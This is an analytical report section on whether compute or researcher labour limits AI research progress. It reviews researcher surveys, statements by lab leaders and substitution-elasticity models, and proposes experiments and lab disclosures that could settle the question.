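CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022 and published the results a year later as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. It drew up a list of about 31,000 people, mostly researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia and 29 percent in industry. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same responses in more detail.

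CSET asked respondents about the project that was their biggest contribution to their field. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

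Most people think their own skills matter, so the questions about what respondents had actually done are more useful. Over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. This suggests many could redesign their work to fit the chips they had, a modest form of replacing compute with labour.

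Academics and industry researchers reported similar hours of chip time on their largest projects and were about equally worried about future access, although academics more often said their needs had outgrown their supply. The answers may be similar partly because people choose projects that fit the resources they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked" by a lack of resources. A researcher like that will report no shortage of compute even if its price determined their choice of topic.

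Respondents differed most clearly by how much compute they used. Heavy users worried more about getting enough and had changed their plans more often for lack of it. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried. But very few respondents worked near frontier scale. DeepSeek-V3's final training run alone took 2.8 million chip-hours, while so few respondents had used more than 500,000 on a project that Gelles and colleagues grouped them with everyone above 50,000. The survey is good evidence that a shortage of chips was not the main constraint on most AI researchers in 2022, but it provides little evidence about the few hundred people whose experiments matter most to this dispute.

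CSET also asked what drives progress in AI. Fifty-nine percent of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven it over the previous decade, but only 40 percent expected it to do so over the next. The figure for better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 percent. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that some self-interest and self-importance might lie behind such answers, since researchers come up with the algorithms.

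### Interviews about automated research

Lab researchers put more weight on compute, at least when they imagine having far more help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee joined the company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

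Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. But the interviewers asked which bottlenecks would keep a project with 900 times the labour from going even faster. With that much labour, almost anything else would become the limit, so someone who thinks today's labs are short of ideas could give the same answer.

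The researchers' estimates of the overall pace of progress are more informative:

| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years | 1.5× |
| 2 | 5 years of progress in 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years of progress in 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years of progress in less than 4 months | 10× |
| 5 | 3 years of progress in 1 year | 3× |

The CES formula gives a rough idea of what these answers imply. This calculation assumes that half of progress comes from software, and that the other half, which comes from larger training runs, doesn't speed up. It also gives labour and research compute equal weights. With 900 times the labour, overall progress would be 2.7 times as fast if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.7, and about 15 times as fast if σ is 1. The five answers range from below 2.7 to above 15, so even people with inside knowledge disagree about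 as widely as the outside theorists do.

Their answers weren't consistent either. The interviewers also asked how much time researchers would save with bug-free experiments, better designs, smaller runs and better allocation of resources. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) multiplied these gains and got an average speed-up of about 14. When the researchers estimated the total directly, the average was about 5. Some answers may also have been influenced by what the researchers hoped would happen. One interviewee was glad that others expected a compute bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

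The interviews are more convincing on details that researchers see every day. The researchers said that small experiments are usually limited by coding time, while large ones are limited by chips and have fewer bugs because teams have already tested the code at small scale. Automated coding should therefore mainly increase the number of small experiments, and the benefit depends on how well their results carry over to large models.

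Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers and engineers which parts of their work AI could take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. Agents were already running experiments by late 2026, sooner than even those two expected. One of the sceptics considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent extremely optimistic. The eight agreed on which tasks were easiest to automate but disagreed about how much automation would help, and the compute dispute is about how much it would help.

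### Academics and lab staff in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. Some of those 11 researchers saw a shortage of compute as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

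Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. A researcher at a frontier lab said human time was currently "a very key constraint on progress", and expected that constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers.

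Lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics have far fewer chips, yet they more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Lab staff said they had watched confident objections fail year after year, while sceptics attributed the labs' optimism to the need to impress investors. Academics also said that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could harm their reputation.

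These counts show which subjects came up, not how strongly people felt about them, so someone who mentioned compute in passing counts the same as someone who thinks it decides everything. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and recruited some through professional contacts and earlier interviewees.

Another small survey points to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. The survey covered eight friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it is the source of the sixfold estimate that Forethought cites for a lab staffed entirely by its best researchers. The eight attributed a factor of about 3.25 to better choice of experiments alone. If they are right, researchers with better judgement could learn much more from the chips they already have.

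### What lab leaders say

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known argument that ideas are now the scarce input. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a smaller lab without a product. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results from a larger version of the same recipe. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He said there were more companies than ideas because scaling had led everyone to do the same thing.

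Sutskever supported this with history. In the 1990s, people had good ideas but their computers were too small to prove them. But AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he said equal about two of today's. On this view, compute is now so plentiful that a lab probably doesn't need the largest amount to show that an idea works.

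Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would tell which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had more research compute relative to its rivals than people assumed, because those rivals use many of their chips to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. He still accepts that research needs a fair amount of compute, and that having the most helps a lab build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same methods.

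Anthropic's Kaplan has the opposite emphasis. He ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource, but he also credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress. The two therefore disagree less than one would expect from their best-known phrases. Both could accept that a lab needs many chips and that how it uses them matters more than it used to.

Each leader's view of what is scarce also suits what their company has, so the two are hard to separate. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, so SSI's investors have to believe that ideas can make up for a smaller budget. Anthropic has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute, so it helps if its investors believe that compute is decisive. DeepSeek's Liang had a similar motive for stressing chips. Sutskever's emphasis may also have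 changed with his job. Patel interviewed him earlier, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and gave one section the heading "New ideas are overrated". The wording may be Patel's, and the field also changed between the two interviews.

### Working with a fraction of the chips

A more precise approach is to ask researchers how much slower their work would go with less compute, or how much faster with more. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, any answer implies an exponent for compute, and a higher exponent means research depends more on compute. For example, if a tenth of the compute leaves research at 40 percent of its speed, the exponent is about 0.40, because 0.1 to the power 0.40 is about 0.40.

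| Who made the estimate | Change in compute | Resulting speed | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI safety researchers (median) | 10 times as much | 1.18× | 0.07 |
| 185 people in a Twitter poll (median) | 10 times as much | 1.2× to 2× | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| The same six safety researchers (median) | A tenth | 0.6× | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for frontier labs | A tenth | 0.4× | 0.40 |
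| Ryan Greenblatt | A fifth | About 0.5× | 0.43 |
| A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team | 10 times as much | 5× | 0.70 |

The AI 2027 forecast is also the source of an exponent of 0.43 that others have used. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this number themselves, starting from the two informal polls. They assumed that frontier researchers depend on compute more than the respondents did, so they lowered the six researchers' answer from 60 to 40 percent. They then estimated that a thirtieth of the compute would leave 22 percent of the speed. Staff working 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time, so they would get about 7 times as much done (30 × 0.22, rounded up). Seven is 30 to the power 0.57, which leaves an exponent of 0.43 for compute.

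Greenblatt's guess doesn't independently confirm that figure, because it comes from a similar formula with an exponent of about 0.5. Greenblatt also expects a cut in compute to slow progress more once AI does the research. Cutting compute to a fifth would then slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 3.5, because the lab could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

In the table, the exponent is higher for respondents who work, or are assumed to work, more closely with large models. This matches the difference between heavy and light users in CSET's survey. The six safety researchers also thought that losing compute would hurt much more than gaining it would help, as the CES formula predicts for complements. But six people in an informal poll can't settle the question, and their work differs a lot from training frontier models.

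Even if researchers accurately predicted how fast their work would go with a fifth of the compute, their answers would barely help to estimate σ. With equal weights, research would run at 39 percent of its present speed if σ is 0.7, 45 percent if σ is 1, and 52 percent if σ is 2, so an answer of "about half" would be consistent with all three values.

### The slow-corporation argument

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, vary labour instead. They imagine three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute in total, where an H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year:

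| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab that has hired fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. SlowCorp is roughly the reverse, with much less labour than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that if having that much less labour slows a lab this much, having at least that much more should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess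 is about 20 times.

Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely slowed but AutomatedCorp would be barely faster has to explain why extra labour happens to stop helping at about the level of today's labs. The argument also includes a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. To them, a company like NormalCorp would look like AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers wouldn't help.

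Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge a possible reason for the asymmetry. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its wheat, but a farm with a hundred times as much water gains little. The CES formula shows how much this matters. The table below uses equal weights, holds compute fixed, and leaves out differences in ability and the waste when many people work in parallel:

| σ | Research slows, with 250 times less labour, by | Research speeds up, with 250 times more labour, by |
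|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61× | 4× |
| 1 | 16× | 16× |
| 2 | 3.5× | 71× |

The symmetry holds only when σ is 1. Otherwise, the more losing labour hurts a lab, the less extra labour helps it, so a strong intuition that SlowCorp would fail could be evidence for the science account. The argument works better if people disagree mainly about how important labour is overall, since a higher weight on labour increases both the harm and the benefit.

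Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that labs are at the special point where neither chips nor staff are plentiful, because compute has grown enormously since AlexNet without either input becoming useless. But labs choose their mix of the two, and a lab that spends sensibly will stay near that point.

One commenter on the post objects that today's methods are designed for today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and it couldn't finish an ordinary pre-training run in a week. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its searches and found ways to train much faster. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say how much slower, and the comparison depends on that.

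Others doubt that 200,000 researchers could work together well, since a thousand groups might repeat the same 20 discoveries. This objection is weaker because AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. Greenblatt replies that even with a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many workers would help about as much as making the staff 5 times as fast.

### Whom to ask, and what

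Researchers at a well-run lab should feel short of both chips and good colleagues, so their wish for more chips shows only that extra compute would be useful. They are also likely to complain more about chips than about ideas, because they notice delays when they are waiting for chips but can't notice that they are missing a better experiment nobody has thought of.

The best people to ask are those who divide research compute among the teams at a frontier lab, because they see every team's requests and know which ones they refused. They should be asked how many of the experiments they refused in the past six months would have been worth running. A large number would suggest a shortage of chips. They should also be asked how many of the experiments they approved their best researcher would have known to skip, since many such experiments would suggest a shortage of research taste.

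They could also identify the smallest run that would have shown the benefit of each method the lab adopted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. If they do, it says, a software-driven intelligence explosion is probably not possible. Staff who approve experiments could use their records to answer whether experiments need this additional compute.

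Researchers who have moved from a university to a frontier lab may be best placed to judge σ, since some of them have worked with a hundredth of the compute per person that they have now. With equal weights, cutting compute to a hundredth would reduce research output to 4 percent of its original level if σ is 0.7, 10 percent if σ is 1, and 30 percent if σ is 2. People could notice differences that large, although someone who moves to a lab also gets new colleagues, better tools and access to unpublished methods.

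## Experiments and disclosures that would separate the two accounts

Labs have usually changed their staff, chips and methods at the same time, which is why much of the evidence fits both accounts. An experiment could change one of these and keep the others fixed. In 2025 Ho and Whitfill proposed three experiments: randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, testing whether small-scale findings hold at large scale, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. They didn't expect experiments to settle everything, partly because only a few companies can afford to run them at frontier scale.

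### Random compute budgets

The researchers with the most chips are often the best researchers, so comparing them with others reveals little about what the chips contribute. An experiment with randomly assigned compute budgets would remove that problem. The organisers would give similar teams different amounts of compute and the same goal, such as making a certain model cheaper to train, then measure how far each team got.

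The experiment would need a third group with a tenth of the normal compute budget, because results from two budgets can't determine σ. If ten times the compute raised output 2.4-fold, σ could be 0.7 with equal weights on compute and labour, or 1 with a weight of 0.38 on compute. Cutting compute to a tenth would lower output 4.2-fold if σ is 0.7, but only 2.4-fold if σ is 1. The science account therefore predicts that cuts hurt output much more than increases help it, and the software account predicts that they don't.

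A short experiment would probably make compute look harder to replace than it is, because researchers who are used to plentiful chips need time to learn to work with few. Teams also talk to each other, so a method found with a large compute budget could soon help teams with small ones. Public programmes that grant chip time to academics could run a cheap version of the experiment by choosing at random among equally good applications, though the results would mostly apply to research far from the frontier.

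A team that loses nine-tenths of its compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as one that grows tenfold with its compute unchanged. In the CES formula, a cut in compute is therefore a good stand-in for abundant labour. In practice, a much larger team may duplicate work or run out of good ideas, and a cut in compute wouldn't reveal either problem.

### Varying labour and compute separately

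*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs should randomly vary both the labour and the experimental compute they give each team. No lab seems to have published such an experiment. The only existing evidence the paper lists on how well one can replace the other is a set of inconclusive regressions by Whitfill and Wu.

The simplest design has four groups of teams. One gets a basic amount of labour and compute, and the other three get more labour, more compute, or more of both. The organisers multiply the gain from extra labour by the gain from extra compute, and compare the product with the gain from raising both. The two are equal if σ is 1, whatever the weights. The product is smaller if σ is below 1, because each input adds little without the other, and larger if σ is above 1.

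The increases have to be big. Doubling one input produces nearly the same gain whatever the value of σ, and multiplying two such gains helps only a little:

| Each input multiplied by | Product of the two gains at σ = 0.7 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 | Teams needed to tell 0.7 from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 | about 23,000 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 19 | about 200 |
| 100 | 14 | 100 | 915 | about 16 |

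The products assume equal weights and constant returns to scale. The last column also assumes that equally equipped teams typically differ in output by a factor of two, and that the organisers have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

AI agents make the hundredfold version affordable. If the basic team gets $1,000 of agents and $1,000 of chip time, and the larger amounts are $100,000 each, sixteen teams would cost about $1.6 million. With people, the eight teams with extra labour might need 100 researchers each for a month, which would cost $19 million in total at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun would be a good place to start, since METR and Prime Intellect have already built most of what the experiment needs.

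A hundred copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, so extra agents might achieve little even if chips weren't scarce. If extra agents add as little when chips are plentiful as when they are scarce, chips aren't what limits them. A fifth group could get a better model instead of more copies, which would show how much research taste adds when compute is fixed.

A speedrun result would apply only to very small models. Repeating the experiment with models 10 and 100 times larger would show whether σ falls as models grow, as the near-frontier version of the science account implies.

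Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. These answers could hardly be used to estimate σ, because they would have to be accurate to within about 5 percent. Asking about a hundred times as many researchers would separate the accounts better, but no manager has experience of such an increase.

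### Do small-scale findings hold at large scale?

In Ho and Whitfill's second proposal, the organisers train models of various sizes with and without each new method, and measure how much compute the method saves at each size. The software account predicts that small runs will identify most of the methods that work in large ones. The science account predicts that many methods will look useful in small runs but fail in large ones and, more importantly, that many methods that work in large runs will look useless in small ones.

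Josephson's case for large experiments draws on a history of mostly successful ideas. Labs rarely scale up an idea that failed in a small run, so nobody knows how many such ideas would have worked at larger scale. A fair test would include scaling up a random sample of them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale-dependent methods can support a case for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Much depends on whether researchers can see in small runs how a method's gains change with scale. To test this, they should use small runs to predict the result of each large run, and record the prediction beforehand. The accuracy of those predictions would be more direct evidence in the dispute than the size of the gains.

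At DeepSeek-V3's prices, testing 20 methods at 10^23 operations each would cost about $3 million. A well-funded university group could afford that, but each run would be only a thousandth the size of a 10^26-operation run. Testing the same methods at 10^25 operations each would cost about $320 million, which only a large lab could afford.

### Separating data from algorithms

Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to vary training data and algorithms independently. Patel and Han have since done this in small runs, where better data contributed more than better models. The next step would be larger runs that include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

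Ho and Whitfill thought that a large role for data could make an explosion less likely, but noted that AI systems could improve data by filtering it or writing new problems. The result would therefore do little to settle the dispute unless the experiment also recorded how each dataset had improved. Gains from better filtering rules would support the software account, since they come from thinking and small tests. Gains from text written by large models would depend on compute. Gains from data bought from human experts would suggest a bottleneck that neither account emphasises.

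### What labs could publish

Labs already have much of the information that these experiments would produce. METR (2026) notes that labs have released a lot of useful data on how AI affects their research, but could release much more. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs, how labs divide R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much AI contributes to new methods. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running those systems.

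Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking automated research. The project came from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Four of the metrics bear on the dispute over compute:

| Metric | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Mixes better algorithms with better data and larger runs |
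| Number of researchers, by team and seniority | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Also changes with funding and the job market |
| Compute used for each activity | Moderate to high | High | Labs may define the activities differently |
| Compute's share of R&D spending (the capital share) | High | Moderate | Also rises with chip prices, larger training runs or waste |

The capital share is the easiest to collect, but it could mislead if a lab published it alone, because it rises both when the lab replaces engineers with AI agents and when it runs more experiments. The breakdown of compute by activity would distinguish these causes, since it lists experiments and internal use of AI models separately, but it is also the figure labs most want to keep secret. Many stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

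Outsiders could repeat Whitfill and Wu's regressions on real data if they had monthly figures for experiments, agents and research staff. The most useful figures would cover periods when one of these inputs changed suddenly.

OpenAI may have had such a change in 2026. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which daily AI spending per researcher rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August, and guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could hardly have quadrupled its research chips in two months, so its progress over the following months would show what a surge in AI labour achieves when compute is nearly fixed. Some of the increase in spending may reflect a higher price per token rather than more work.

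A lab could easily turn the next such change into an experiment by giving a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest. If each team's chip allocation stayed fixed, the difference between the halves would show how much an improvement in AI labour speeds up real frontier research. A month may be too short for important results to appear, and teams without the model would get some of its benefit through shared code. Even so, this would be the kind of randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, measuring what extra capability adds to productivity.

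Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) would make the results of such trials easier to interpret. It lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, on a scale from 0 to 5. If labs all used this list, they could report uplift separately for writing experiment code and for choosing the next experiment, which would help show whether they lack programmers or research taste.

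### Efficiency gains at a fixed scale

Davidson wants labs to correct their efficiency figures for growth in training compute. Suppose a lab's best model took 10^25 operations to train in 2025, and its best model in 2026 took 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the usual calculation gives a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, the lab would train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at fixed scale is 2.5-fold.

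The extra training run would cost about $16 million at DeepSeek-V3's prices, which is little for a leading lab. The lab might understate the gain if it had tuned its new methods for larger runs, or overstate it by choosing flattering benchmarks. The corrected figure would improve estimates of r, but separating the two accounts would also require figures for research compute, because a lab could achieve the same gain with a few clever experiments or a vast number of ordinary ones.

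Two models from 2026 show how much depends on this figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. This assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so r is 1. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, though it has been rising. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the actual effect would already exceed it. But the 9 percent estimate relies on the uplift engineers report, which overstates the effect on research if experiments are scarce.

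*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone would leave research held back by the tasks that still need people, and capability gains alone would spread the same chips over more tasks.

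Each part has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual growth of 0.92 log points by research staff growth of 0.86, which gives 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. That gives a return of 3.45.

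Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1 and an explosion followed. In another 37 percent, only efficiency fell short. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth produced one. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

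The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. As Tadepalli acknowledges, it leaves out compute for experiments, so it assumes away the bottleneck at the centre of the science account. As a rough correction, if σ is 1 and compute has the weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, the return on efficiency has to exceed 3 to produce an explosion. Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for that return ends at 2.52, so fewer than one simulation in forty would still do so. Better data on efficiency would therefore be most useful to people who already believe that experiments won't hold research back, while everyone else first needs to know how well labour can replace experiments.

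### Which results would change minds

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) describes a pilot survey that tested which results would change people's forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR defined this as two years with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

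| Forecasters | Median chance of a tripling | If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

AI success on month-long projects would bring the two groups' views close together. Scores above the human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly change either group's views, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

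The experts' forecasts barely changed, however. They thought a tripling unlikely even if AI outperformed people at a month of research. A shortage of compute could explain that, but so could doubts about how soon labs would use such systems widely. The survey didn't include forecasts conditional on the value of σ or the outcome of a compute experiment. A follow-up could include them, and organisers could use the answers to choose an experiment before paying for it. The pilot had few participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so it can show little more than that the method works.

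### Simulating a cut in compute

Models of research with fixed or reduced compute can also help design tests. In a 2026 simulation based on the AI Futures Project's model, a company loses 90 percent of the compute it uses for experiments, training runs and running AI researchers. Progress then takes about six times as long as it would have if compute had stayed at its old level, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is nearly tenfold at first because new training runs are much smaller, then eases as better methods get more out of each operation.

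The simulation is not independent evidence for the science account, because the modellers polled AI researchers to estimate one of its most important inputs, how strongly research depends on compute for experiments. A lab could test the simulation if it had to move most of its research chips to customers for several months, which the model implies would slow research severely. If research hardly slowed, the weight on compute would have to be much lower than the poll suggested.

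### Which tests should come first

This ranking gives the most weight to how far a test would separate the accounts, and then to whether anyone is likely to run it:

| Test | How far it would separate the accounts | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hundredfold changes in AI labour and compute, separately | Far, at the scale tested | High: about $1.6 million, and outsiders can run it |
| 2. A new model for half of a lab's teams, with chips fixed | Far, and at the frontier | Moderate: cheap, but only a lab can do it |
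| 3. Monthly research compute, agent use and staff, with efficiency at fixed scale | Fairly far if the inputs move apart | Moderate: labs have the data but guard it |
| 4. Small-run forecasts checked in large runs, including rejected ideas | Fairly far, on whether research needs large experiments | High up to 10^23 operations, low beyond |
| 5. Random compute budgets for human teams | Fairly far | Low at labs, moderate in academia |
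| 6. Data and algorithms varied independently | Not far | High in small runs |
| 7. Asking managers about doubled inputs | Hardly at all | Very high |

The agent experiment comes first because it needs no lab's permission and could produce a result within months. The staggered release of a new model would be more convincing, since it would measure real research at a leading lab, but the lab would have to keep half of its teams on an older model for a while.

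Secrecy is the main obstacle to the third test. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on compute use and the capital share in confidence, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would hide the differences between labs that are needed to estimate σ. An auditor with access to each lab's figures could estimate σ and publish only the result.
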